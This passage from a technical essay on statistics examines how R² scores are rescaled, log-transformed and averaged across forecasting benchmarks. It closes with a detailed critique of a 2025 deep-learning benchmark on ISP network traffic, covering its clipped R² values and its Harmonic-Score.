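| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Without D, the order is C, A, B. With D, it is B, C, A, although the forecasts from these three models are the same. D widens the range on every series to between 10 and 10.8, so the rescaled means rank the models in the same order as their plain mean R². If both D and A are removed, B and C tie at 0.5, because with two models each one's rescaled mean is the share of series on which it has the higher R².

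The method also magnifies tiny differences. R² scores of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.902 become 0, 0.5 and 1, and so do scores of 0, 0.45 and 0.9.

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared models on 45 datasets, using R² for regression. They observed that the worst scores came from outlier models and revealed little about how hard a dataset is. For regression, they therefore set the 0 of the rescaled range at the median test error instead of the worst, and raised all negative results to 0.

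*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that its maintainers keep updating, uses Elo ratings as its main measure and offers a similar score as an alternative. The formula in *Lost in Aggregation* (Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 to the lowest error and 0 to the median model's error or anything worse. For regression, the error is RMSE.

This rule gives A, B and C mean scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Adding D changes these means to 0.42, 0.43 and 0.61. C stays first, and the means would be the same if D scored −10,000 instead of −10. But each additional weak model still shifts the median, and the rule removes all differences between models in the weaker half.

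Setting poor results to 0, like any floor, can favor models that do very well on some datasets and very badly on others. Tschalzev and colleagues found little sign of this on TabArena, which had 27 models and 51 datasets when they studied it. They added a hypothetical model that came first on some datasets and last on all the others. Even when it came first on more than half of the datasets, it did not rank in the top ten on the rescaled score, probably because the leading models come close to the best result on most datasets.

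TabArena also reports "improvability", the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than a given model's, so lower values are better. Adding a poor model doesn't change a model's improvability, because the only other model it depends on is the best one. With RMSE as the error, A, B and C average 32%, 30% and 22%. A new model that beat all three on any task would change these averages.

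Using the same reference scores for every model keeps one model's rescaled score from depending on which others are in the comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which combines results from many AI benchmarks, rescales each one between a lower and an upper reference and keeps values outside that range instead of clipping them. The developers replaced the upper references as stronger models appeared, and they warn that combined scores are directly comparable only when computed with the same references.

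### Scoring logarithms

When observations range over several orders of magnitude, the largest ones account for nearly all of SST and often most of SSE. Taking logarithms of the observations and forecasts before computing R² makes the contributions more even. Each error is then the logarithm of the ratio of forecast to observation, so forecasting 20 when the value is 10 counts the same as forecasting 2,000 when it is 1,000.

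| | Values | R² on the original scale | R² on logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | | |
| Forecast P | 2, 20, 200, 500 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Forecast Q | 100, 100, 100, 1,000 | 0.97 | 0 |

P is off by a factor of two on every value. Q is exact on the two largest values but 100 times too high on the smallest. Someone preparing for floods would prefer Q, and someone tracking a river's low flows, P.

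*PRecover 1.0* (Simm, Beucler and Hoose, 2026) reports R² on both the original scale and logarithms. It uses machine learning to estimate how fast processes such as the merging of cloud droplets into rain run in a weather simulation, because storing all these rates takes too much space. For ten rates added up over ten minutes, the mean R² was about 0.41 on the original scale and 0.76 on logarithms. For the same rates at a single moment, the scores were much closer, at 0.72 and 0.79.

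Simm and colleagues keep R² on the original scale as their main measure because larger rates usually matter more. They use the logarithmic score to check whether a low R² reflects a few large errors or poor forecasts throughout. When they summed the rates over longer periods, the logarithmic score changed little but the original score fell considerably. They conclude that longer periods mainly make the very high values harder to recover.

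For one baseline, they recalculated the rate of rain formation directly from the simulation's equations and saved output, and got an R² of −2.74. The baseline's RMSE was about 135 times its mean absolute error, so a few huge errors must have produced the negative score.

Kieokaew and colleagues scored their electron forecasts only on logarithms. The intensity of the electrons can rise 10,000-fold in a storm, so they took logarithms of both the observed and the forecast values. Their forecasts three days ahead scored −0.48, which means they did worse than predicting the mean of the logarithms. This score can't be converted into one for the electron intensity itself. At six hours ahead, their best model averaged about 0.9, while repeating the last observation averaged 0.70.

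That difference matters for satellite operators, who worry about the peaks. Kieokaew and colleagues report that their best model underestimated storm peaks by 5% to 10% in the logarithm. If the true intensity is 10,000, its base-10 logarithm is 4. A 10% shortfall gives 3.6, which is an intensity of about 4,000, less than half the true value.

The best forecast also changes when the score is computed on logarithms. If a value is equally likely to be 1 or 100, the best single forecast is the mean, 50.5, on the original scale and the geometric mean, 10, on the logarithmic scale. Someone who forecasts 10 every day for a year will underestimate the yearly total by about 80%. The models of Simm and colleagues predict logarithms, which may be one reason their average rates for rain formation and for freezing rain were too low.

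Zeros and negative values have no logarithm, so Simm and colleagues first predict whether a rate is large enough to count, and train separate models for positive and negative rates. A common shortcut is to add 1 to every value, but the score then depends on the units, since adding 1 changes a flow of 0.5 cubic metres far more than the same flow written as 500 litres.

### What a reader can recover

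| Method | What it preserves | What it discards | Can a reader recover R²? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (2 − R²), or C2M | Order of models on each series, and whether each beats the baseline | Most of the difference between bad scores | Yes for a single series, since R² = 2 − 1 / score; not from an average |
| Worst-to-best rescaling | Order and relative spacing of models on each series | Whether any model beats the baseline, and how large the gaps are | Only with the best and worst R² for that series |
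| Best-to-median rescaling, negatives set to 0 | Order and relative spacing in the better half | All differences in the weaker half | Only above the median, and only with both reference scores |
| R² on logarithms | Size of proportional errors | Size of errors in the original units | No; it takes the observations and forecasts |

Rounding can prevent readers from recovering the original R² even where the formula allows it. An R² of −74 becomes 0.013, which would appear as 0.01 in a table with two decimals, as would any R² from about −65 to −198.

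Some published scores combine several of these steps. Grinsztajn and colleagues took logarithms of outcomes with a few very large values, such as house prices, then rescaled the scores and raised the negative ones to 0. A reader who wants the R² for the prices themselves would have to compute it from the predictions.

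## A worked case: eight models of internet traffic

*Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Real-World ISP Network Traffic Forecasting* (Koumar, Smoleň and colleagues, 2025) shows many of these problems at once. It compares seven neural networks with a moving average on 1,831 series from a Czech network. The moving average had the worst mean RMSE of the eight models but the best mean R². The paper also combines the two measures into a new one, the Harmonic-Score, which ranks the GRU network first. The paper's tables are detailed enough to work out why the two averages disagree and what the new score measures.

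### Data, models and scoring

The data are hourly traffic totals for 283 institutions, 548 subnets (separate parts of an institution's network) and 1,000 individual IP addresses. The study covered 18 measurements, such as the number of connections, but the main tables report only the number of bytes transmitted.

Koumar and colleagues fitted a separate model to each series, training it on the first 14 weeks, validating it on the next two and testing it on the last 24 without retraining. The record starts on 9 October 2023, so the training data covered an autumn term and a Christmas break, and the test ran from late January to mid-July.

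Many devices send nothing for hours or days. Koumar and colleagues filled these gaps with zeros, then rescaled each series so that its training values ran from 0 to 1. An RMSE of 0.15 is therefore 15% of that series' training range. Test values can be far above 1 if traffic grows.

The models forecast the next 1, 24 or 168 hours from the previous 24, 168 or 744 hours, in five combinations. The moving average forecasts the mean of those previous hours. Koumar and colleagues call it the baseline, but R² compares every model, including this one, with the mean of the test observations, so the moving average can score slightly above or below 0.

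GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks, which process a series step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. RCLSTM is an LSTM with many of its connections removed. GRU-FCN and LSTM-FCN add convolutional layers, which detect short patterns. ResNet and InceptionTime rely mainly on convolutional layers.

### Opposite winners

| Model | Mean RMSE | Mean R² | Mean Harmonic-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.170 | −0.289 | 0.1484 |
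| LSTM | 0.170 | −0.257 | 0.1488 |
| LSTM-FCN | 0.171 | −0.451 | 0.1501 |
| GRU-FCN | 0.172 | −0.543 | 0.1525 |
| RCLSTM | 0.222 | −0.562 | 0.1704 |
| ResNet | 0.182 | −0.731 | 0.1712 |
| Moving average | 0.518 | 0.017 | 0.2141 |
| InceptionTime | 0.332 | −4.808 | 0.4604 |

As in the earlier example with two series, the averages disagree because a few series with large errors dominate the mean RMSE and a few flat ones dominate the mean R².

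The moving average's high RMSE comes mostly from the IP addresses, which account for 82% of its overall gap with GRU. Its RMSE there averaged 1.01, compared with 0.156 for GRU. On institutions the two were close, at 0.150 and 0.121.

The rescaling makes such large errors possible. If one test hour has 100 times as much traffic as the busiest training hour, its rescaled value is about 100. A model that misses it has an RMSE of at least 1.6 over the 4,032 test hours, about ten times GRU's average, even if it forecasts every other hour exactly.

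The moving average's lead on R² also depends on the group and the horizon. It had the highest R² on addresses in all five settings, and on institutions and subnets whenever the models forecast 24 or 168 hours. Several networks beat it on institutions when forecasting one hour ahead. RCLSTM, using the previous day's data, had an R² of 0.20 compared with the moving average's 0.09, although RCLSTM had the highest RMSE of the seven networks in that setting.

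The overall figures are plain means of the three group means, so each institution counts about 3.5 times as much as each address. Koumar and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the dataset, ask users to report the groups separately and not to combine them.

### Silent addresses

For the IP addresses, the share of missing values in a series had a correlation of −0.69 with R². Koumar and colleagues explain this by saying that sparse traffic is noisy and irregular, and therefore hard to forecast. But filling gaps with zeros also flattens a series, which lowers R² even when the errors are small.

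Suppose an address is active in 40 of the 4,032 test hours, each time with a rescaled value of 0.1. SST is then 0.396. If a network forecasts 0.03 for every hour, SSE is 3.79 and R² is −8.6. Its RMSE is still only 0.031, a fifth of GRU's average on addresses. Forecasting zero for every hour gives an R² of −0.01. We can't tell from the correlation alone how much of the decline in R² comes from harder forecasting and how much from smaller SST.

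To avoid dividing by zero when an address is silent throughout the test period, Koumar and colleagues add a small constant, ε, to the denominator:

R² = 1 − SSE / (SST + ε)

They don't state the value of ε, which can change R² a great deal. If a model forecasts 0.001 for every hour of a test period with no traffic, SSE is 0.004. R² is then about −4,000 if ε is 0.000001 and 0.60 if ε is 0.01.

Some zeros mean only that an address was not yet in use. One university began giving public addresses to its WiFi users in late November 2023, so some addresses are empty for the first seven weeks of training. A monitoring probe was also broken from 21 May to 4 June 2024, two of the 24 test weeks. The recorded traffic was too low during that time, so a model that forecast the real traffic correctly would have received a lower score.

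### Total squared error from the published tables

The tables also give the standard deviation of RMSE across series, so the models can be compared by total squared error too. A model's average MSE per series equals the square of its mean RMSE plus the square of that standard deviation. All the series have the same length, so the ratio of two models' average MSEs is also the ratio of their total squared errors.

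For one-hour forecasts on addresses, GRU's RMSE has a mean of 0.149 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so its average MSE is 0.69. The moving average's RMSE has a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 2.86, so its average MSE is 9.20. GRU's total squared error is therefore 92% lower.

| Group | Forecast | GRU, mean R² | Moving average, mean R² | GRU's total squared error compared with the moving average's |
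|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 1 hour, from the past day | 0.08 | 0.09 | 50% lower |
| Institutions | 168 hours, from the past month | −0.53 | −0.01 | 16% higher |
| Subnets | 1 hour, from the past day | −0.10 | 0.12 | 52% lower |
| Subnets | 168 hours, from the past month | −0.61 | 0.00 | 48% lower |
| Addresses | 1 hour, from the past day | −0.46 | 0.00 | 92% lower |
| Addresses | 168 hours, from the past month | −0.50 | −0.09 | 90% lower |

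The moving average has the higher mean R² in all six rows, and GRU has lower total squared error in five of them. GRU does badly on many quiet series and much better on those with large values.

The 90% in the last row is hard to believe. It would mean that GRU removed nine-tenths of the squared error on single addresses, which Koumar and colleagues found the hardest to forecast. Yet GRU's week-ahead forecasts were worse than the moving average's even on institutions, which they found the easiest.

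The range of the test values adds to the doubt. For one-hour forecasts on addresses, the moving average's R² was close to 0 for almost every address, so its RMSE was close to the standard deviation of the observations. That RMSE averaged 1.01, but values between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5. Some addresses must therefore have had test values far outside their training range. GRU would have had to forecast those values accurately, even a week ahead, with nothing like them in its training data.

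The study may have scored the moving average and the networks differently on a few extreme addresses, and the published averages don't show whether it did. Until someone checks the individual forecasts, the moving average's last place on RMSE is weak evidence that the networks are better.

### Signs of clipping in the R² table

For the Harmonic-Score, Koumar and colleagues cap RMSE at 11 and set a floor of −10 on R². They chose these limits after seeing the results, so that the central 95% of the results would fall within them. They describe the clipping only as a step in calculating the Harmonic-Score and don't mention it when they present the R² table.

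They seem to have clipped the R² scores in the table too. None of the table's 120 means is below −10, though InceptionTime's mean R² for forecasts of 24 and 168 hours was between −8.85 and −9.22 in all three groups. Without a floor, a single score of −10,000 among the 1,000 addresses would lower the mean by about 10, and series with almost no traffic can easily produce scores that low.

The standard deviations are also consistent with clipping at −10. For 24-hour forecasts on institutions, InceptionTime's R² had a mean of −9.22 and a standard deviation of 2.2. We would get both figures if 89% of the institutions scored −10 and the rest averaged about −3 with little variation. Other mixtures are possible, but it would be a strange coincidence if most of the 283 institutions had unclipped scores just above −10. Clipping is therefore very likely, though this is an inference.

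If InceptionTime's scores of −10 were clipped, the table understates how badly it did, because the original scores could have been −11 or −11,000. InceptionTime would also account for most of the clipped results. Its 24-hour and 168-hour forecasts are two of the 40 combinations of model and window setting, or 5% of all results, and most of them seem to have scores of −10.

Those forecasts may also reflect a fault in the setup. InceptionTime's mean RMSE at these horizons was 0.48 to 0.61, several times that of most other networks, but the standard deviation of its RMSE across series was slightly lower than GRU's. A model that was wrong by about half the training range on nearly every series would produce this pattern. Koumar and colleagues instead point out that InceptionTime was designed to classify series, not forecast them.

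The clipped values also appear on two CESNET web pages. *Benchmark 5a79f6cd3506*, where researchers can compare new models with published results, lists the −9.22, and *Benchmark 0f4fbc0419ce* lists −9.18 for the 168-hour forecasts. Neither page mentions a floor, so someone who compares a new model's unclipped scores with these figures could wrongly conclude that the new model is worse.

### What the Harmonic-Score measures

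The harmonic mean of two numbers a and b is 2ab / (a + b). Koumar and colleagues apply it to RMSE and the error ratio, 1 − R², after clipping both at 11:

Harmonic-Score = 2 × RMSE × (1 − R²) / (RMSE + 1 − R²)

Lower is better. They chose the harmonic mean to penalise extreme values and to give both measures a similar influence.

The harmonic mean penalises extremes in the F1 score, which combines two measures of a classifier's accuracy, because it stays close to the lower input and a low score is bad. Low errors are good, so the harmonic mean of two errors stays close to the better result. It can never exceed twice the smaller error, however large the other is.

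The table shows this for an RMSE of 0.15.

| R² | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Harmonic-Score | 0.120 | 0.231 | 0.261 | 0.279 | 0.296 |
| Ordinary average of RMSE and error ratio | 0.125 | 0.325 | 0.575 | 1.075 | 5.575 |

At an RMSE of 0.15, lowering R² from 0 to −10 makes the Harmonic-Score only 13% worse. The two measures also don't have a similar influence. At the same RMSE and an R² of 0, raising RMSE by 10% increases the score by 8.6%, while raising the error ratio by 10% increases it by 1.2%. A geometric mean would come closer to the stated aim, because a 10% rise in either input would have the same effect.

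Replacing 1 − R² with MSE / s_y², where s_y² is the variance of the observations, shows what the score does on one series before any clipping:

Harmonic-Score = 2 × MSE / (RMSE + s_y²)

On a flat series, s_y² is tiny and the score is about 2 × RMSE, so R² has almost no influence on the series where it is most negative. When s_y² is much larger than RMSE, the score is about 2 × (1 − R²).

This also makes the score depend on the units, because RMSE, unlike the error ratio, has units. If Koumar and colleagues had calculated RMSE in bytes, nearly every value would have reached the cap of 11, and R² would have decided most of the ranking.

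The final order matches the order by RMSE, except that RCLSTM moves ahead of ResNet and the moving average moves ahead of InceptionTime. On an address where the moving average has an RMSE of 10 and an R² of 0, its Harmonic-Score is only 1.8, so its largest errors count for much less than in the mean RMSE.

This also helps locate those errors. For one-hour forecasts on addresses, the moving average's RMSE has a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of 2.86, and its mean Harmonic-Score is 0.300. These figures are consistent with an RMSE close to 10 on about a tenth of the addresses and about 0.07 on the rest. Since 10 is close to the cap of 11, the RMSE table may also contain clipped values.

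GRU ranks first, 0.0004 (0.25%) ahead of LSTM. But LSTM has the better mean R², and the study includes no test of whether the gap is larger than chance would produce. Koumar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that GRU gives the most precise forecasts, followed by LSTM.

### A fixed mixture of 80% and 20%

Sikora and Kontogiannis (2026), in *Exploratory Analysis of Deep Learning Models for Forecasting Meteorological Parameters*, combine the two measures in a simpler way. They forecast evaporation, the dryness of the air, wind speed and wind direction for a site in Greece, and calculate a Weighted Quality Score:

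score = 0.8 × (1 − RMSE / range) + 0.2 × R²

The range is the largest test observation minus the smallest. They limit R² to between 0 and 1, so a negative R² counts as 0. None of their published overall R² scores is 0. Even if one were, the RMSE part would still distinguish a slightly bad model from a very bad one.

The best model's score of 0.828 for the next 24 hours is less impressive than it sounds, because the published RMSE and R² values imply that always forecasting the mean would score about 0.61, with an RMSE of about 23% of the range. A ten-layer network with an R² of only 0.03 scored 0.62. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 0.61 to 1, and readers need the score of a simple baseline to interpret the other scores.

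R² has a weight of 20% in the combined score, and the rescaled RMSE has 80%, but R² accounts for 62% of the difference between the best model and the ten-layer network (0.127 of 0.204). This is because R² differs much more between the two models (0.668 against 0.033) than the rescaled RMSE does (0.133 against 0.229).

Apart from a few near-ties, the mixture ranks the models as RMSE does, so it adds little to the comparison. All the scores may also be too high, because Sikora and Kontogiannis shuffled overlapping stretches of the record before splitting them into training and test data.

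### Later advice and later results

Koumar and colleagues (2025) write that they follow the dataset's recommended usage, but they report plain means of R² instead of the variance-weighted mean that the dataset paper recommends. The dataset paper does accept a plain mean with a standard deviation as a first summary.

A variance-weighted mean computed on the rescaled values would give most of the weight to the addresses with extreme test values, whose RMSE figures are doubtful. If it were computed on bytes, a few large institutions would get most of the weight. *CESNET-TimeSeries 26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a longer version of the dataset, gives six institutions half of all the traffic. The variance weights would be even more concentrated than the traffic, because a series with ten times the traffic and the same relative swings has a hundred times the variance.

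Liu, Farkiani and Crowley (2025), in *Time-Series Foundation Models for ISP Traffic Forecasting*, tested TTM, a small IBM model already trained on data from other fields, on the 40-week dataset. They kept and flagged very low R² scores instead of clipping them, noting that nearly constant series can cause such scores. However, the averages in their summary table leave out the top and bottom 5% of results.

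| Group | Mean RMSE | Mean R² | Standard deviation of R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 0.055 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Subnets | 0.054 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Addresses | 0.032 | −1.39 | 8.68 |

The addresses have the lowest RMSE and by far the lowest R². Even after the trimming, the standard deviation of 8.68 shows that some very low scores remain. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues score each 96-hour forecast separately and then average the scores. An address with no traffic during those 96 hours has an SST of zero for that forecast, however busy it is the rest of the time.

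Liu and colleagues describe their results as directly comparable with the 2025 benchmark and conclude that TTM matches or beats GRU and LSTM. The comparison is weak because they tested on the last 30% of the record instead of the last 60%, forecast 96 hours instead of 1, 24 or 168, and trimmed the results instead of clipping them. Their averages also mean something different. The benchmark must have scored many forecasts together at least for the one-hour horizon, because a one-hour forecast contains a single observation, so its SST is zero and its R² would be undefined.

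The choice of summary statistic also affects their conclusion about extra training. They write that training TTM further on 10% to 50% of the data left the median RMSE and R² effectively unchanged. But in their table, the trimmed mean R² for institutions fell from 0.25 to −0.22 with 10% of the data and to 0.19 with 50%.

The 2026 dataset addresses some of these problems. It covers 995 days instead of 40 weeks and includes five samples of 1,000 addresses, each drawn from a group with a similar share of missing values. Researchers can therefore report R² separately for dense and sparse series. The sparsest group, with more than 80% of values missing, contains 82% of all addresses, and the densest contains 2.8%, so merging the five equal samples would misrepresent the whole network.

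Koumar and colleagues now recommend a standard split, with two full years for training and the rest for testing, and separate results for each test year. They list the monitoring outages so that users can exclude them, and advise against filling in the gaps. Their tests suggest that 24 weeks is a long time to go without retraining. After about 2.3 months, a simple seasonal model trained only once had more than 1.5 times the error of one that was retrained regularly.

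They still recommend the variance-weighted R², and their guidelines don't cover constant series or floors. In their own forecasting tests, they mostly report medians of MASE and of a percentage error.

### What a re-analysis should report

A re-analysis of the 2025 benchmark should start with the moving average's errors on the IP addresses, since the main result depends on them. It should recompute every model's RMSE from the forecasts with the same rescaling and no cap, and list the addresses where RMSE exceeds 1. It should also check InceptionTime's longer forecasts for a constant error.

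It should then publish SSE, SST and the number of test hours for every series and model, in bytes and without clipping, so that readers can calculate whichever summary they need. This would also avoid mistakes such as the one in CESNET's *Univariate forecasting*, where the example code calculates MSE but labels it RMSE, so a model with an RMSE of 0.1 would appear to have an RMSE of 0.01.

The analysts should score nearly silent series separately by RMSE, as suggested in the discussion of clipping. They should identify these series with a threshold in bytes, based on what matters to a network operator, and report how many fall below it in each group. They should also leave out the two weeks when the probe was broken.

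For the remaining series, a useful table would give each model's pooled R², the geometric mean of its error ratios against the moving average, and the share of series on which it beats the moving average. It should report these separately for institutions, subnets and addresses, and for each forecast length.

The comparison also needs a stronger simple forecast, such as the value at the same hour a week earlier. Traffic at many institutions follows a weekly pattern, which a moving average over a day or a month can't reproduce. A model that beats only the moving average may have learned only the difference between weekdays and weekends.

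The analysts should test whether gaps as small as the one between GRU and LSTM would hold in a different sample of series. Treating the 1,831 series as independent would make the results look too certain, because some of them contain the same traffic. Almost 75% of the institutions have a single subnet, so about 210 series appear in the data twice, once as an institution and once as a subnet. Resampling whole institutions, together with their subnets and addresses, would avoid counting the same traffic as separate evidence.
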